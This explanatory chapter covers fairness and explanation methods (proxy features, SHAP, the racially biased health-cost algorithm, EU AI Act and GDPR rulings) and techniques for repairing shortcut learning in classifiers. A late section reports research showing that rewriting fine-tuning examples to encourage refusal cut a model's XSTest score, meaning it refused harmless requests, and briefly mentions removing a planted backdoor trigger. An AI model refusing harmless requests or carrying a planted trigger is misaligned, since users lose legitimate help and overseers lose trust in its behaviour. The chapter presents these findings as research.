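- The model may use a stand-in, which is a feature correlated with a protected attribute, such as a postcode. A faithful explanation names the postcode but not the group it stands in for.
- The labels may record an injustice or measure the wrong thing. A faithful explanation describes how the model predicts those labels, which is no help in judging whether it should be predicting them.

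*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) describes a related distinction in US law. Disparate treatment means using a protected attribute, or a stand-in for one, to make decisions. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking process produces different outcomes for different groups. An explanation of one decision can be evidence of disparate treatment, but detecting disparate impact requires comparing outcomes across many people.

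### A credit model that gives sex a score of zero

In an invented example, 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan. The lender's model scores applicants 0.7 if they have worked for five years without a break and 0.3 otherwise, and the lender approves scores above 0.5. The applicant data has a column for sex, but the developers have forced the model to ignore it. Eighty of the men and 40 of the women have five years of unbroken work.

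The lender therefore approves 80 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women, a ratio of 0.5. Under US law a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact, as Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) note in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*.

The average score is 0.54, so a woman with a career break is 0.24 below average. The marginal version of SHAP attributes all of this to her employment record and exactly zero to sex, because changing the sex column never changes the output. Anyone with an unbroken record gets +0.16 for it. The average attribution to the employment record is then

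$$\text{men: } 0.8(0.16)+0.2(-0.24)=0.08,\qquad \text{women: } 0.4(0.16)+0.6(-0.24)=-0.08$$

Men score 0.62 on average and women score 0.46. The employment record accounts for the entire gap of 0.16, but nobody can see that without collecting many explanations and sorting them by sex.

Conditional SHAP gives sex a score of −0.04 for every woman and +0.04 for every man, because sex helps to predict the employment record. As with income and postcode in the earlier loan example, these scores show that the two columns are linked, not that the model uses sex.

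Neither version shows whether the employment record is a fair reason. People with career breaks may repay less often, among both men and women. Or breaks may make no difference within either sex, and the employment record may predict repayment only because it partly reveals who is a woman. Sharma cites a US Federal Reserve definition that counts a feature as a proxy only in the second case. The marginal attribution is −0.24 in both cases, so the lender would have to compare repayment records within each sex to find out which one applies.

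### Testing what a column reveals

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) defines proxy discrimination as the presence of a correlate of a protected class that causally influences the output. Attribution and counterfactual methods address the causal influence, but the correlation has to be established from another source, usually a dataset that records group membership. In *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, Sonna and Grastien (2025) propose a way to explain proxies in single decisions that also relies on background knowledge about which features are linked to which groups.

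An overall correlation can miss a stand-in. Nearly everyone who attended a women's college is a woman, but most women attended other colleges, so the column may correlate only weakly with sex. A model can still treat those graduates differently. Sharma's test therefore looks for the most revealing range of values in a column:

$$\max_R P(Z=1\mid X\in R)\ \ge\ T,\qquad T=\frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}$$

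Here $Z=1$ means a person belongs to the group, $R$ is a range of values of the column $X$, $\pi$ is the group's share of all applicants, and $B$ is the strength of evidence the lender requires. In the invented example, 60 of the 80 people with career breaks are women. The odds that an applicant is a woman rise from 1:1 overall to 3:1 among those with career breaks, so the test flags the column if the lender sets $B$ at 3 or lower.

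The adjustment for $\pi$ protects small groups. With a fixed threshold of 95 percent, a column would need a $B$ of 19 to be flagged for a group that makes up half the applicants, but about 614 for a group that makes up 3 percent. Columns that reveal membership of a small minority would almost never be flagged.

Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, leaves the choice of $B$ to the lender and suggests using features that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, as reference points. This is practical, but it makes existing practice the standard. The test also checks one column at a time, so it can miss columns that identify a group only in combination. And because it examines the data without the model, it can't show whether the model uses a flagged column. An attribution can help answer that.

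### The model that predicted cost instead of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a fault that testing for stand-ins would probably not have found. US health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer and colleagues obtained one widely used algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, along with its inputs and label.

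The inputs were age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, all taken from a year of insurance claims. The developers had excluded race. The label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year, used as the measure of need. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered whether to enrol those above the 55th.

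Obermeyer and colleagues didn't use feature attribution. For a high-scoring patient, a faithful attribution would very likely have listed high past costs, several serious diagnoses, and the medications that go with them. A doctor would have found all of these sensible. They are also good predictors of cost, so the explanation would have been right about the model. But feature attribution scores only the inputs, so it could not have marked the label as the problem.

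The fault appeared when the researchers compared patients who had the same score. Let $R$ be the risk score and $H$ a measure of the patient's health in the following year. If the score means the same thing for both groups, then

$$E[H\mid R,\text{Black}]=E[H\mid R,\text{White}]$$

This roughly held with cost as $H$. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. It failed badly with the number of active chronic conditions as $H$. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure than White patients with the same score.

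Both results are possible because Black patients' care cost about $1,801 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of conditions. A model that predicts cost accurately must therefore understate Black patients' illness. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap, including poverty, which makes care harder to reach even for insured people, and the way doctors and Black patients interact. When the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients below it, the Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

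This comparison needed each patient's race and health records, including diagnoses and laboratory results, and neither was in the model or its training labels. The records may miss illness that no doctor diagnosed, which would tend to make the measured gap too small if Black patients have less access to care.

To check that the label was responsible, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

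| Label | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The models all predicted each other's labels reasonably well, so ordinary accuracy figures did little to show how much the choice of label mattered. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Using a label that combined health with cost reduced the measured bias by 84 percent.

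Human review had corrected very little of the bias. Doctors saw information from patients' records alongside the scores, but 19.2 percent of the patients who enrolled were Black, close to the 18.3 percent that random enrolment at each score level would have produced. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health at each level would have raised the share to 26.9 percent.

### Whether explanations help people notice unfair decisions

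Goyal and colleagues trained loan models on real records from a lending website, adding an invented gender for each borrower, assigned so that women repaid late more often. Some models used this protected attribute directly, while others used a stand-in, the borrower's university, because several of the universities were women's colleges. Each of the 350 participants saw ten applicants with the model's predictions, which favoured 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women, and decided whether each applicant would repay on time. Some participants also saw a bar chart of each feature's contribution to the prediction.

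When the model used gender, people who saw the charts were significantly better at recognising that it was unfair. When it used the university, the charts made no significant difference. In both cases, people who saw the charts accepted fewer women, which made their decisions less equal. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have helped people rationalise the predictions. The charts also raised measured accuracy, but this is a weak argument for using them because the researchers had built the link between gender and late repayment into the data, so decisions that followed the bias were counted as correct.

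Before participants saw a second set of ten applicants, the researchers told them all that the model was biased and told some of them which universities were associated with women. Without charts, people told both facts rated the university model as less fair but did not make fairer decisions. With charts, disclosure improved both ratings and decisions. The charts had already named the university, but people also needed to know its association with gender.

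An explanation can also hide the attribute that drives a model's predictions. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* used a model that predicts that every Black man will fail the bar exam and that everyone else will pass. It is right 93.7 percent of the time, but predicting a pass for everyone would be right 94.8 percent of the time. People who saw accuracy figures, charts of the candidate's grades and profiles of similar candidates agreed with the model in 82.6 percent of cases, compared with 69.5 percent for people who saw less. Only three of the 83 participants gave even a partly correct account of what drove the predictions. The researchers deliberately left out feature importance scores because those would have exposed the model, so the experiment isn't evidence against attributions. It does show that accurate details do little to protect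 people from trusting a discriminatory model when the explanation omits the relevant attribute.

Another approach is to show people the bias itself. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to grant or deny parole under three conditions: alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The recommendations were balanced across groups, and the charts were simulated. The researchers measured unfairness as the absolute difference between each person's accuracy on Black and White candidates. They report that people's decisions were significantly fairer with the recommendations and chart than without AI help.

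A simpler explanation is that participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and chance produces a smaller absolute gap when there are more decisions. Participants were right about 60 percent of the time in every condition. The last column of the table shows the average gap that chance alone would produce in people who are right 60 percent of the time for both races.

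| Condition | Decisions | Reported gap (points) | Gap expected from chance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 | about 27 |
| AI recommendations | 16 | 16.7 | about 19 |
| Recommendations and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 | about 14 |

Daish and colleagues write that in a simulation before the study, the different numbers of decisions had no significant effect. That is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic, and the accuracy gaps are not good evidence that the charts helped. An experiment with equal numbers of decisions could show whether they did.

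### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act treats the data and the individual decision separately. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers must also take suitable measures against any they find. The article covers assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, which were the source of the health-cost model's error. Explaining a model's outputs may help providers examine the data but can't replace that examination.

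Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation using the system to explain, clearly and meaningfully, the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

A regulation amending the EU AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the regulation postponed the obligations for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those for credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These obligations include Article 10. Article 86, which was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, is in a different chapter of the Act, so whether the postponement covers it has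 to be checked in the amended text.

The amendment also affects who can look for bias. Comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to them, and EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin and health. A new Article 4a allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists some of the conditions: synthetic or anonymised data must be insufficient for the purpose, and the provider must delete the sensitive data after correcting the bias. The permission now extends to providers and users of all AI systems and models, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

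US lenders usually lack data on applicants' group membership, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses. Sharma points out that these estimates pull a group's share in each range of a column's values towards its overall average. A column that is a proxy for group membership can therefore look harmless unless the lender lowers the threshold for flagging it.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people refused credit in the EU a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, so they don't have to wait for the AI Act. The leading case on what this means is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The information she later received suggested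 that her credit standing was very good. It also listed certain social and demographic data as having "equal weighting", which didn't explain the refusal.

The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. In the terms used for explanation methods, the explanation must be faithful. It must also be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person to what extent different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed.

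The right can apply even when another company makes the final decision. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a company "draws strongly" on it (Arthur Cox, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*).

### What one person's explanation can show about the dataset

In the invented credit example, the lender could tell a woman that it would have approved her if her employment record had been unbroken. This explanation is true, brief and useful. If the record is wrong, she can have it corrected, and if it's right, she can argue that time spent caring for a child shouldn't count against her. But a man with a career break would receive the same explanation. She couldn't learn from it that the lender approves men twice as often as women, or that most people with career breaks are women.

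It would also give her no information about the repayment records the model learned from. Those records might be accurate, or earlier loan officers might have recorded women's late payments more strictly than men's. Her own data can be correct in either case, and the GDPR's right to check personal data covers only data about her.

An explanation would be more revealing if it included what the model predicts. A patient left out of a care programme might learn that his medical costs had been low, which seems a reasonable sign of good health. If he learned that the software predicts costs rather than illness, he could object that he had avoided the doctor because he couldn't get time off work. He might then suspect a fault in the label, but he would still need other patients' records to show that it affected one group more than another.

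In CK's case, an expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the explanation against them. If it also recorded group membership, such a list could reveal unequal treatment. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company that considers such information to contain trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. An authority with the list could compare groups, which no single applicant can do, although the ruling doesn't require it to. Comparing the scores would be more reliable than comparing the explanations, because a developer can build a discriminatory model whose explanations appear unbiased.

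## Confirming a fault, correcting the data and retraining

An explanation may leave an investigator suspecting, for example, that a classifier recognises horses by their source tag. Changing the data on that basis alone is risky, because the explanation may be unfaithful or the tag may hardly matter. A safer order of work is:

1. State the suspected fault as a prediction that could turn out to be false.
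2. Test the prediction on examples that played no part in forming it.
3. Count how often the cue occurs with each label in the training data.
4. Correct the data, or change how the model learns from them.
5. Retrain the model, and train another in the same way on the uncorrected data for comparison.
6. Test both models separately on each combination of label and cue.

A useful prediction specifies a change and its expected result. For the horse classifier, the prediction might be that pasting a source tag onto photographs without horses will make the classifier label most of them "horse", while pasting a plain patch of the same size will not. A cue insertion test measures this effect with the spurious score. Testing the prediction on fresh examples matters because anyone who reads hundreds of heat maps will notice some patterns that arose by chance.

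Suppose the prediction holds, and the investigator counts the tags in an invented training set of 1,000 photographs:

| | With tag | Without tag |
|---|---|---|
| Horses | 400 | 100 |
| Other subjects | 10 | 490 |

Of the 410 tagged photographs, 400 (97.6 percent) show a horse. A classifier that looked only at the tag would label 890 of the 1,000 photographs (89 percent) correctly, and would do just as well on a test set with the same composition. But it would get every untagged horse and every tagged car wrong, so its accuracy averaged over the four groups would be only 50 percent. The last step therefore tests each group separately.

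Those tests need enough examples. A test set of 1,000 photographs with the same composition has only ten tagged photographs of other subjects. If a model gets eight right, its true accuracy on that group could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 percent. The investigator should collect more tagged photographs of other subjects or make them by pasting tags onto untagged ones.

Ordinary test accuracy may fall after a successful repair. Anders and colleagues expect this because the cue helped on test images that shared it. The comparison model shows how much of any change comes from retraining alone. If only the model trained on corrected data loses the fault, that is good evidence that the data caused it, as in the ablations on Tülu 3.

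### Choosing a correction

| Correction | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Relabel examples | The recorded answers are wrong and someone can establish the right ones |
| Remove examples | The faulty examples are few or teach nothing else of value |
| Rebalance the groups | Every combination of label and cue already has enough examples |
| Collect counterexamples | Some combinations are rare or missing, and new data are affordable |
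| Edit the cue out, or paste it across classes | The cue is easy to separate from the rest of the input |
| Penalise reliance on the cue | The cue is hard to edit, or the data have to stay as they are |

Relabelling suits datasets with individual label errors and cases like the health-cost algorithm, where all the labels measured the wrong thing. It would not help the horse classifier, because every label is correct.

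Removing the 400 photographs of tagged horses would leave only 100 photographs of horses and lose the other information about horses that the removed ones contain. The only tagged photographs left would be the ten of other subjects, so a tag would perfectly predict that a photograph does not show a horse. The investigator would have to delete those ten as well.

To rebalance by sampling, the investigator would take the same number of photographs from each of the four groups. The smallest group has ten, so the new training set would have only 40. Weighting keeps all 1,000 photographs but makes some count more than others. For the groups to have equal total weight, each tagged photograph of another subject must count 25 times as much as an average photograph, and each tagged photograph of a horse 0.625 times as much. A large network can still memorise the ten photographs in the smallest group,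 however heavily they count, and go on using the tag for everything else.

Collecting 390 more tagged photographs of other subjects and 390 more untagged photographs of horses would solve the problem. Each class would then have 400 tagged and 490 untagged photographs, so the tag would not help predict the label. Collecting only the tagged photographs of other subjects would solve only part of the problem. Half of the tagged photographs would show horses, but only 17 percent of the untagged ones would, so the classifier could still treat a missing tag as evidence against a horse.

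It is easier to paste tags onto existing photographs. If the investigator adds them to 390 of the untagged photographs of other subjects, each class has 400 tagged and 100 untagged photographs. Half of the tagged photographs then show horses, as do half of the untagged ones. Erasing the existing tags would also work, but Anders and colleagues point out that adding a mark is often easier than removing one, because an opaque mark destroys the pixels beneath it. The pasted tags have to look like the originals, because if they were even slightly sharper, a network could learn to tell them apart and keep using the original ones. Pasting new tags over those on the horse photographs as well would remove this difference.

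### Penalising reliance on a cue

Right for the Right Reasons, a method by Ross and colleagues, leaves the data alone and adds a penalty to the loss during training. Someone marks the parts of each input that should not matter, and the penalty grows with their attribution scores. In simplified form, the loss is

$$L=L_{\text{label}}+\lambda\sum_j (m_j r_j)^2$$

where $r_j$ is the attribution score of pixel $j$, $m_j$ is 1 if the pixel lies in a forbidden region and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This suits a tag in a corner. It doesn't suit a colour cast, which covers the pixels that the model ought to use.

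Class artifact compensation (ClArC), a family of methods that Anders and colleagues introduced, uses a concept vector for the cue instead of a region of the image. Let $a$ be an image's activations at one layer and $v$ a concept vector of length 1 that points towards "tag". The methods replace $a$ with

$$a'=a-v\,(v\cdot a)+v\,(v\cdot z)$$

which sets the amount of "tag" to that of a reference point $z$ and leaves all other directions unchanged. For example, if $v=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $a=(2,\,1)$, the image has 2.0 units of "tag". If the reference has 0.5, the new activations are $(1.1,\,-0.2)$.

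Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) uses the average of images without the cue as its reference, so the later layers process every image as if it lacked the cue. It can work without retraining. Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) instead adds the cue to images of every class, either in the pictures or in their activations, and continues training until the later layers stop relying on it. Anders and colleagues tested A-ClArC on their handwritten-digit networks, which had been trained on data where some digits in one class were coloured. These networks were about 99 percent accurate on ordinary test digits, but some fell to around 10 percent when every digit was coloured. After further training with a fifth of the digits in every class coloured, all of them were nearly as accurate on coloured digits as on ordinary ones.

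Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), a later version by Dreyer and colleagues, adds a penalty to the loss:

$$L=L_{\text{label}}+\lambda\,\big(\nabla h(a)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The quantity in brackets is the sensitivity that TCAV measures. In the earlier hospital tag example, it was 0.5, so the penalty would be $0.25\lambda$. Training can reduce the penalty by making the pneumonia score less sensitive to the tag.

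Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) uses counterfactual explanations to produce new training images:

1. For each image, a generative model makes realistic changes until the classifier's conclusion flips.
2. A teacher, normally a human expert, judges whether the changed image really belongs to the other class.
3. If it doesn't, the classifier responded to something irrelevant. The changed image joins the training set with its original label.
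4. If it does, the method discards the image, because the classifier responded to a proper feature.
5. The classifier trains further on the enlarged dataset.

If adding a tag to a photograph of a car changes the horse classifier's prediction, CFKD adds the tagged photograph to the training set, labelled as a car. Nobody has to name the tag or record which photographs contain it. CFKD can also create examples for a group that has none, which rebalancing cannot do.

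### A comparison of the methods

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) complains that researchers rarely compare repair methods with each other. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared three explanation-based methods with two popular baselines that don't use explanations:

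- Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) gives more weight during training to whichever groups the model handles worst.
- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer on a small set with equally many examples from each group. It assumes that the earlier layers have already learned the proper features and that the last layer merely gives the cue too much weight.

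Both baselines need group labels, which record each example's class and whether it contains the cue. The ClArC methods need such labels to compute the concept vector and, in this study, to choose the best settings.

The study used five image datasets. In Squares, the task was to judge the brightness of a small square, and the cue was the brightness of the background. The other tasks, with their cues in parentheses, were to recognise smiling (the opacity of a watermark), blond hair (gender), cancer in tissue samples (the colour cast of each hospital's images) and the maturity of ovarian follicles (their size). All but the follicle dataset had two versions, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the cue matched the label in 98 percent of each class. In the asymmetric version, the cue was unevenly distributed in only one class. The rarest groups had eight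 training images and two validation images each.

On symmetric Squares, the uncorrected classifier labeled 97.5 percent of the validation images correctly, but its average accuracy over the four groups in the test set was 51.1 percent. The table gives this average for each method when the method had the true group labels. The last row is the plain average of each column.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
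|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
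| Tissue, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Average | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

The explanation-based methods generally did better than the baselines. CFKD was the most consistent, with the best result on six of the nine datasets and the second-best on two more. It failed on the asymmetric tissue data, where average accuracy didn't change and accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1 to 36.2 percent. Delzer and Bender inspected the generated images but couldn't tell why, since judging them takes expert knowledge of tissue samples.

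The size of CFKD's lead should be treated with some caution, partly because Delzer and Bender had both worked on CFKD before. In addition, a model replaced the human expert, and it was trained on a version of the data in which all the groups were the same size. CFKD therefore drew on clean data that the other methods did not have, although a real expert would bring similar knowledge.

The comparison also put the baselines at a disadvantage. The developers of DFR recommend retraining the last layer on images held back from the original training, but Delzer and Bender reused training images to give every method the same data. On most datasets that meant 32 images, which the classifier usually already labelled perfectly, so there was little error left to learn from. DFR did much better on the follicles, where 372 images were available. Group DRO is normally used to train a model from the start,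 but here it was used to repair one already trained. The results are good evidence about repairing a biased classifier with very little data, but weaker evidence about which method is best when data are plentiful.

### Unreliable group labels and tiny validation groups

Few real datasets come with group labels, so Delzer and Bender repeated the experiment with labels from SpRAy. They found usable clusters for only five of the nine datasets. The table gives the average group accuracy with true labels and then with SpRAy's labels.

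| Dataset | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 → 52.1 | 61.3 → 64.2 | 78.6 → 76.1 | 79.6 → 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9 → 68.8 | 77.1 → 76.8 | 85.2 → 76.2 | 92.4 → 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5 → 54.0 | 56.3 → 59.6 | 65.9 → 64.6 | 68.7 → 57.0 |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 81.8 → 77.5 | 81.0 → 77.0 | 81.5 → 76.5 | 75.1 → 75.8 |
| Follicles | 82.7 → 76.1 | 79.2 → 73.5 | 76.6 → 78.3 | 79.8 → 68.8 |

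SpRAy's labels were nearly perfect for Squares but much worse for subtler cues. In the symmetric smiling data, only 20 percent of the images it placed in one of the rare groups belonged there. In the symmetric tissue data, the clusters reflected black bars that covered part of some images, and in the blond data they often reflected the colour of the background. These may be shortcuts too, but they weren't the ones under study.

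Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender had to draw the clusters by hand on plots of the heat maps, after trying many settings. They already knew the cue, and they doubt that someone who didn't know it could have reproduced the result.

The tiny validation groups made it hard to choose the best model even with true labels. With two images in a group, measured accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. A model that is right half the time on such images has a one in four chance of getting both right, so a search through many settings will probably find some that look perfect by luck. On the follicles, the version of P-ClArC that did best in validation scored 76.6 percent on the test set, while another version, with a differently computed concept vector, scored 81.1 percent.

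This also explains why worse labels sometimes gave better results. RR-ClArC gained seven points on symmetric Squares with SpRAy's labels, most likely because validation happened to pick a better model. Someone with only a few counterexamples may do better to use them to test the repair, and to pick a correction method with few settings to tune.

### Deleting, reweighting or rewriting examples in language models

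A developer can also keep the prompt in a language model's training example and rewrite the answer. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares this with deleting the same examples or doubling their weight.

Luo and colleagues targeted abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. They used influence functions to rank the fine-tuning data of four open models with one to seven billion parameters. They then changed 2.5 percent of the examples, taken from the top or bottom of the ranking, and retrained each model from the same starting point with the examples in the same order. For comparison, they made the same changes to random examples.

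One example that supposedly weakened abstention asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know?", and the recorded answer confidently compared them. The rewriting replaced such answers with an acknowledgement that the model couldn't answer, drawn from a varied pool so that the model wouldn't learn a single stock phrase.

Deleting or doubling the examples had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the same examples clearly increased abstention, and rewriting them to encourage an answer reduced it. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples. Most of the increase was on the two kinds of question the ranking targeted, so the models hadn't simply become less likely to answer questions in general.

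Influence scores estimate the effect of reweighting an example, but here they worked better for choosing which examples to rewrite than which to delete. One possible reason is that deleting a few examples leaves many similar ones in the data, while rewriting them gives the model something new to learn. Deletion can still work when a distinct set of examples causes the fault. For instance, the planted trigger almost stopped working after Li and colleagues removed the most influential examples.

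Luo and colleagues used OLMo2-7B to repeat the experiment on refusals of harmful requests. They used WJB-Harmful and HarmBench to test whether the model handles harmful requests safely, and XSTest to detect refusals of harmless ones. Higher scores are better on all three.

| Change to the training examples | WJB-Harmful | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
| Delete those ranked most harmful to refusal | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.516 |
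| Double the weight of those ranked most helpful | 0.779 | 0.816 | 0.536 |
| Rewrite the most helpful to encourage refusal | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.252 |
| Rewrite random examples to encourage refusal | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.504 |
| Rewrite the most helpful to discourage refusal | 0.334 | 0.416 | 0.252 |
| Rewrite random examples to discourage refusal | 0.346 | 0.631 | 0.444 |

Rewriting the most helpful examples to encourage refusal made the model safer but halved its XSTest score. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to the model refusing harmless requests. This may not fully explain it, because the score was equally low when the rewriting discouraged refusal. Choosing examples by influence mattered less in some tests than in others. On WJB-Harmful, rewriting random examples to discourage refusal did almost as much damage as rewriting the most influential ones.

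The method suits behaviours where people can write down the right answer. It would be harder to use against Tülu 3's tendency to write code in response to formally worded prompts, because each training answer is right for its own prompt.

### When the model moves to another shortcut

Removing one shortcut can make a model rely more on another. After the message headers were removed, for example, the newsgroup classifier relied more on the names of frequent posters. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) uses a simple linear model to show how a repair can make some groups worse off even if it doesn't strengthen the remaining shortcut.

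Suppose a classifier adds up three pieces of evidence for "horse": the shape of the animal, the source tag and the hurdles in the background. Each has a strength of

$$s=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the share of training photographs in which that evidence agrees with the label. Let the strengths be 3 for the shape, 4 for the tag and 2 for the hurdles. These correspond to agreement in about 95, 98 and 88 percent of photographs. Evidence that points to "horse" counts as positive and evidence that points away counts as negative, so the classifier recognises a horse if the total is above zero.

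| Photograph of a horse | Original | Hurdles corrected | Tag corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurdles but no tag | 3 − 4 + 2 = 1 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Neither | 3 − 4 − 2 = −3 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

If the developer corrects only the hurdles, the classifier stops recognising untagged horses that stand beside them, because the hurdles had been making up for the missing tag. The worst total still improves, from −3 to −1, and Alavi proves that in this model a further correction never lowers accuracy on the worst group. If the developer corrects only the tag, the classifier gets every group right, because the shape then outweighs the remaining shortcut. This favours correcting the strongest shortcut first, and a developer may not have to remove them all.

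Alavi reports that neural networks trained on synthetic and real images showed the same pattern. The exact rule assumes that the correction reaches every training example. In a simulation where only half of the examples were edited, the classifier still relied somewhat on the corrected shortcuts, and only 35 percent of the predicted losses occurred. A developer should therefore search for shortcuts again after each repair and test combinations of cues, because an average over all untagged horses would hide the group for which performance had worsened.

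### When the repair removes useful information

A concept vector may point partly towards something the model needs to classify images correctly. P-ClArC removes everything along that direction from every image, so it works well only if the valid features lie in other directions. Delzer and Bender note that it also applies to all classes alike. Ignoring hurdles may be right for recognising horses, but would be a mistake if another class were "steeplechase". The watermark study by Clark and colleagues raised a related danger, since a network may need to detect a mark in order to discount it.

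Edits to the data can do similar damage. An image editor that erases a tag from the corner might also erase a horse that was standing there, and leave the label "horse" on an empty field. Alavi calculates how many such mistakes the linear model can tolerate. If the proper feature agrees with the label in a share $p$ of examples and one uncorrected shortcut agrees in a share $\rho$, the highest tolerable share of bad edits is

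$$\delta^*=\frac{p-\rho}{2p-1}$$

With the shape at 0.95 and the hurdles still uncorrected at 0.88, the limit is about 8 percent. With no shortcut left, $\rho$ becomes 0.5 and the limit rises to 50 percent. The tolerance can also be far smaller. In a simulation where the features otherwise matched the labels perfectly, a single bad edit among 1,000 examples reduced accuracy on the worst group to zero once the model had fitted that edit. Standard regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting every example exactly, restored some tolerance.

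Checking a random sample of the edits by hand takes comparatively little work. If an inspector finds no bad edits in a sample of 100, the true share of bad edits is below 3 percent with 95 percent confidence. Alavi's method includes such a check. When it relied entirely on generated edits, it outperformed ordinary training on five of six benchmarks but did worse than with exact edits.

### When only the heat map improves

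A heat map that no longer highlights the cue isn't enough to show that a repair worked, so researchers also have to check accuracy. When Anders and colleagues applied A-ClArC to the ImageNet watermark on garbage trucks, the heat-map scores on the watermark fell steadily, but accuracy on images with the watermark hardly changed because the network had barely relied on it. The heat maps also improved for the jigsaw outlines, which did affect the network, and A-ClArC brought accuracy on those altered images back up to about 50 percent.

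Methods that penalise attribution scores directly carry a greater risk. Anders and colleagues cite research in which models produced almost arbitrary heat maps while their predictions stayed the same. Training could therefore satisfy the penalty in Right for the Right Reasons by changing the scores but not what the model relies on.

A test can miss the same part of a fault that the repair missed. In some of their experiments, Anders and colleagues used the same concept vector to correct a network and to add the cue for testing. The corrected networks did very well, even the one that still used parts of the ocarina pattern. Inserting the actual pattern into new photographs would test whether the network still responds to it.
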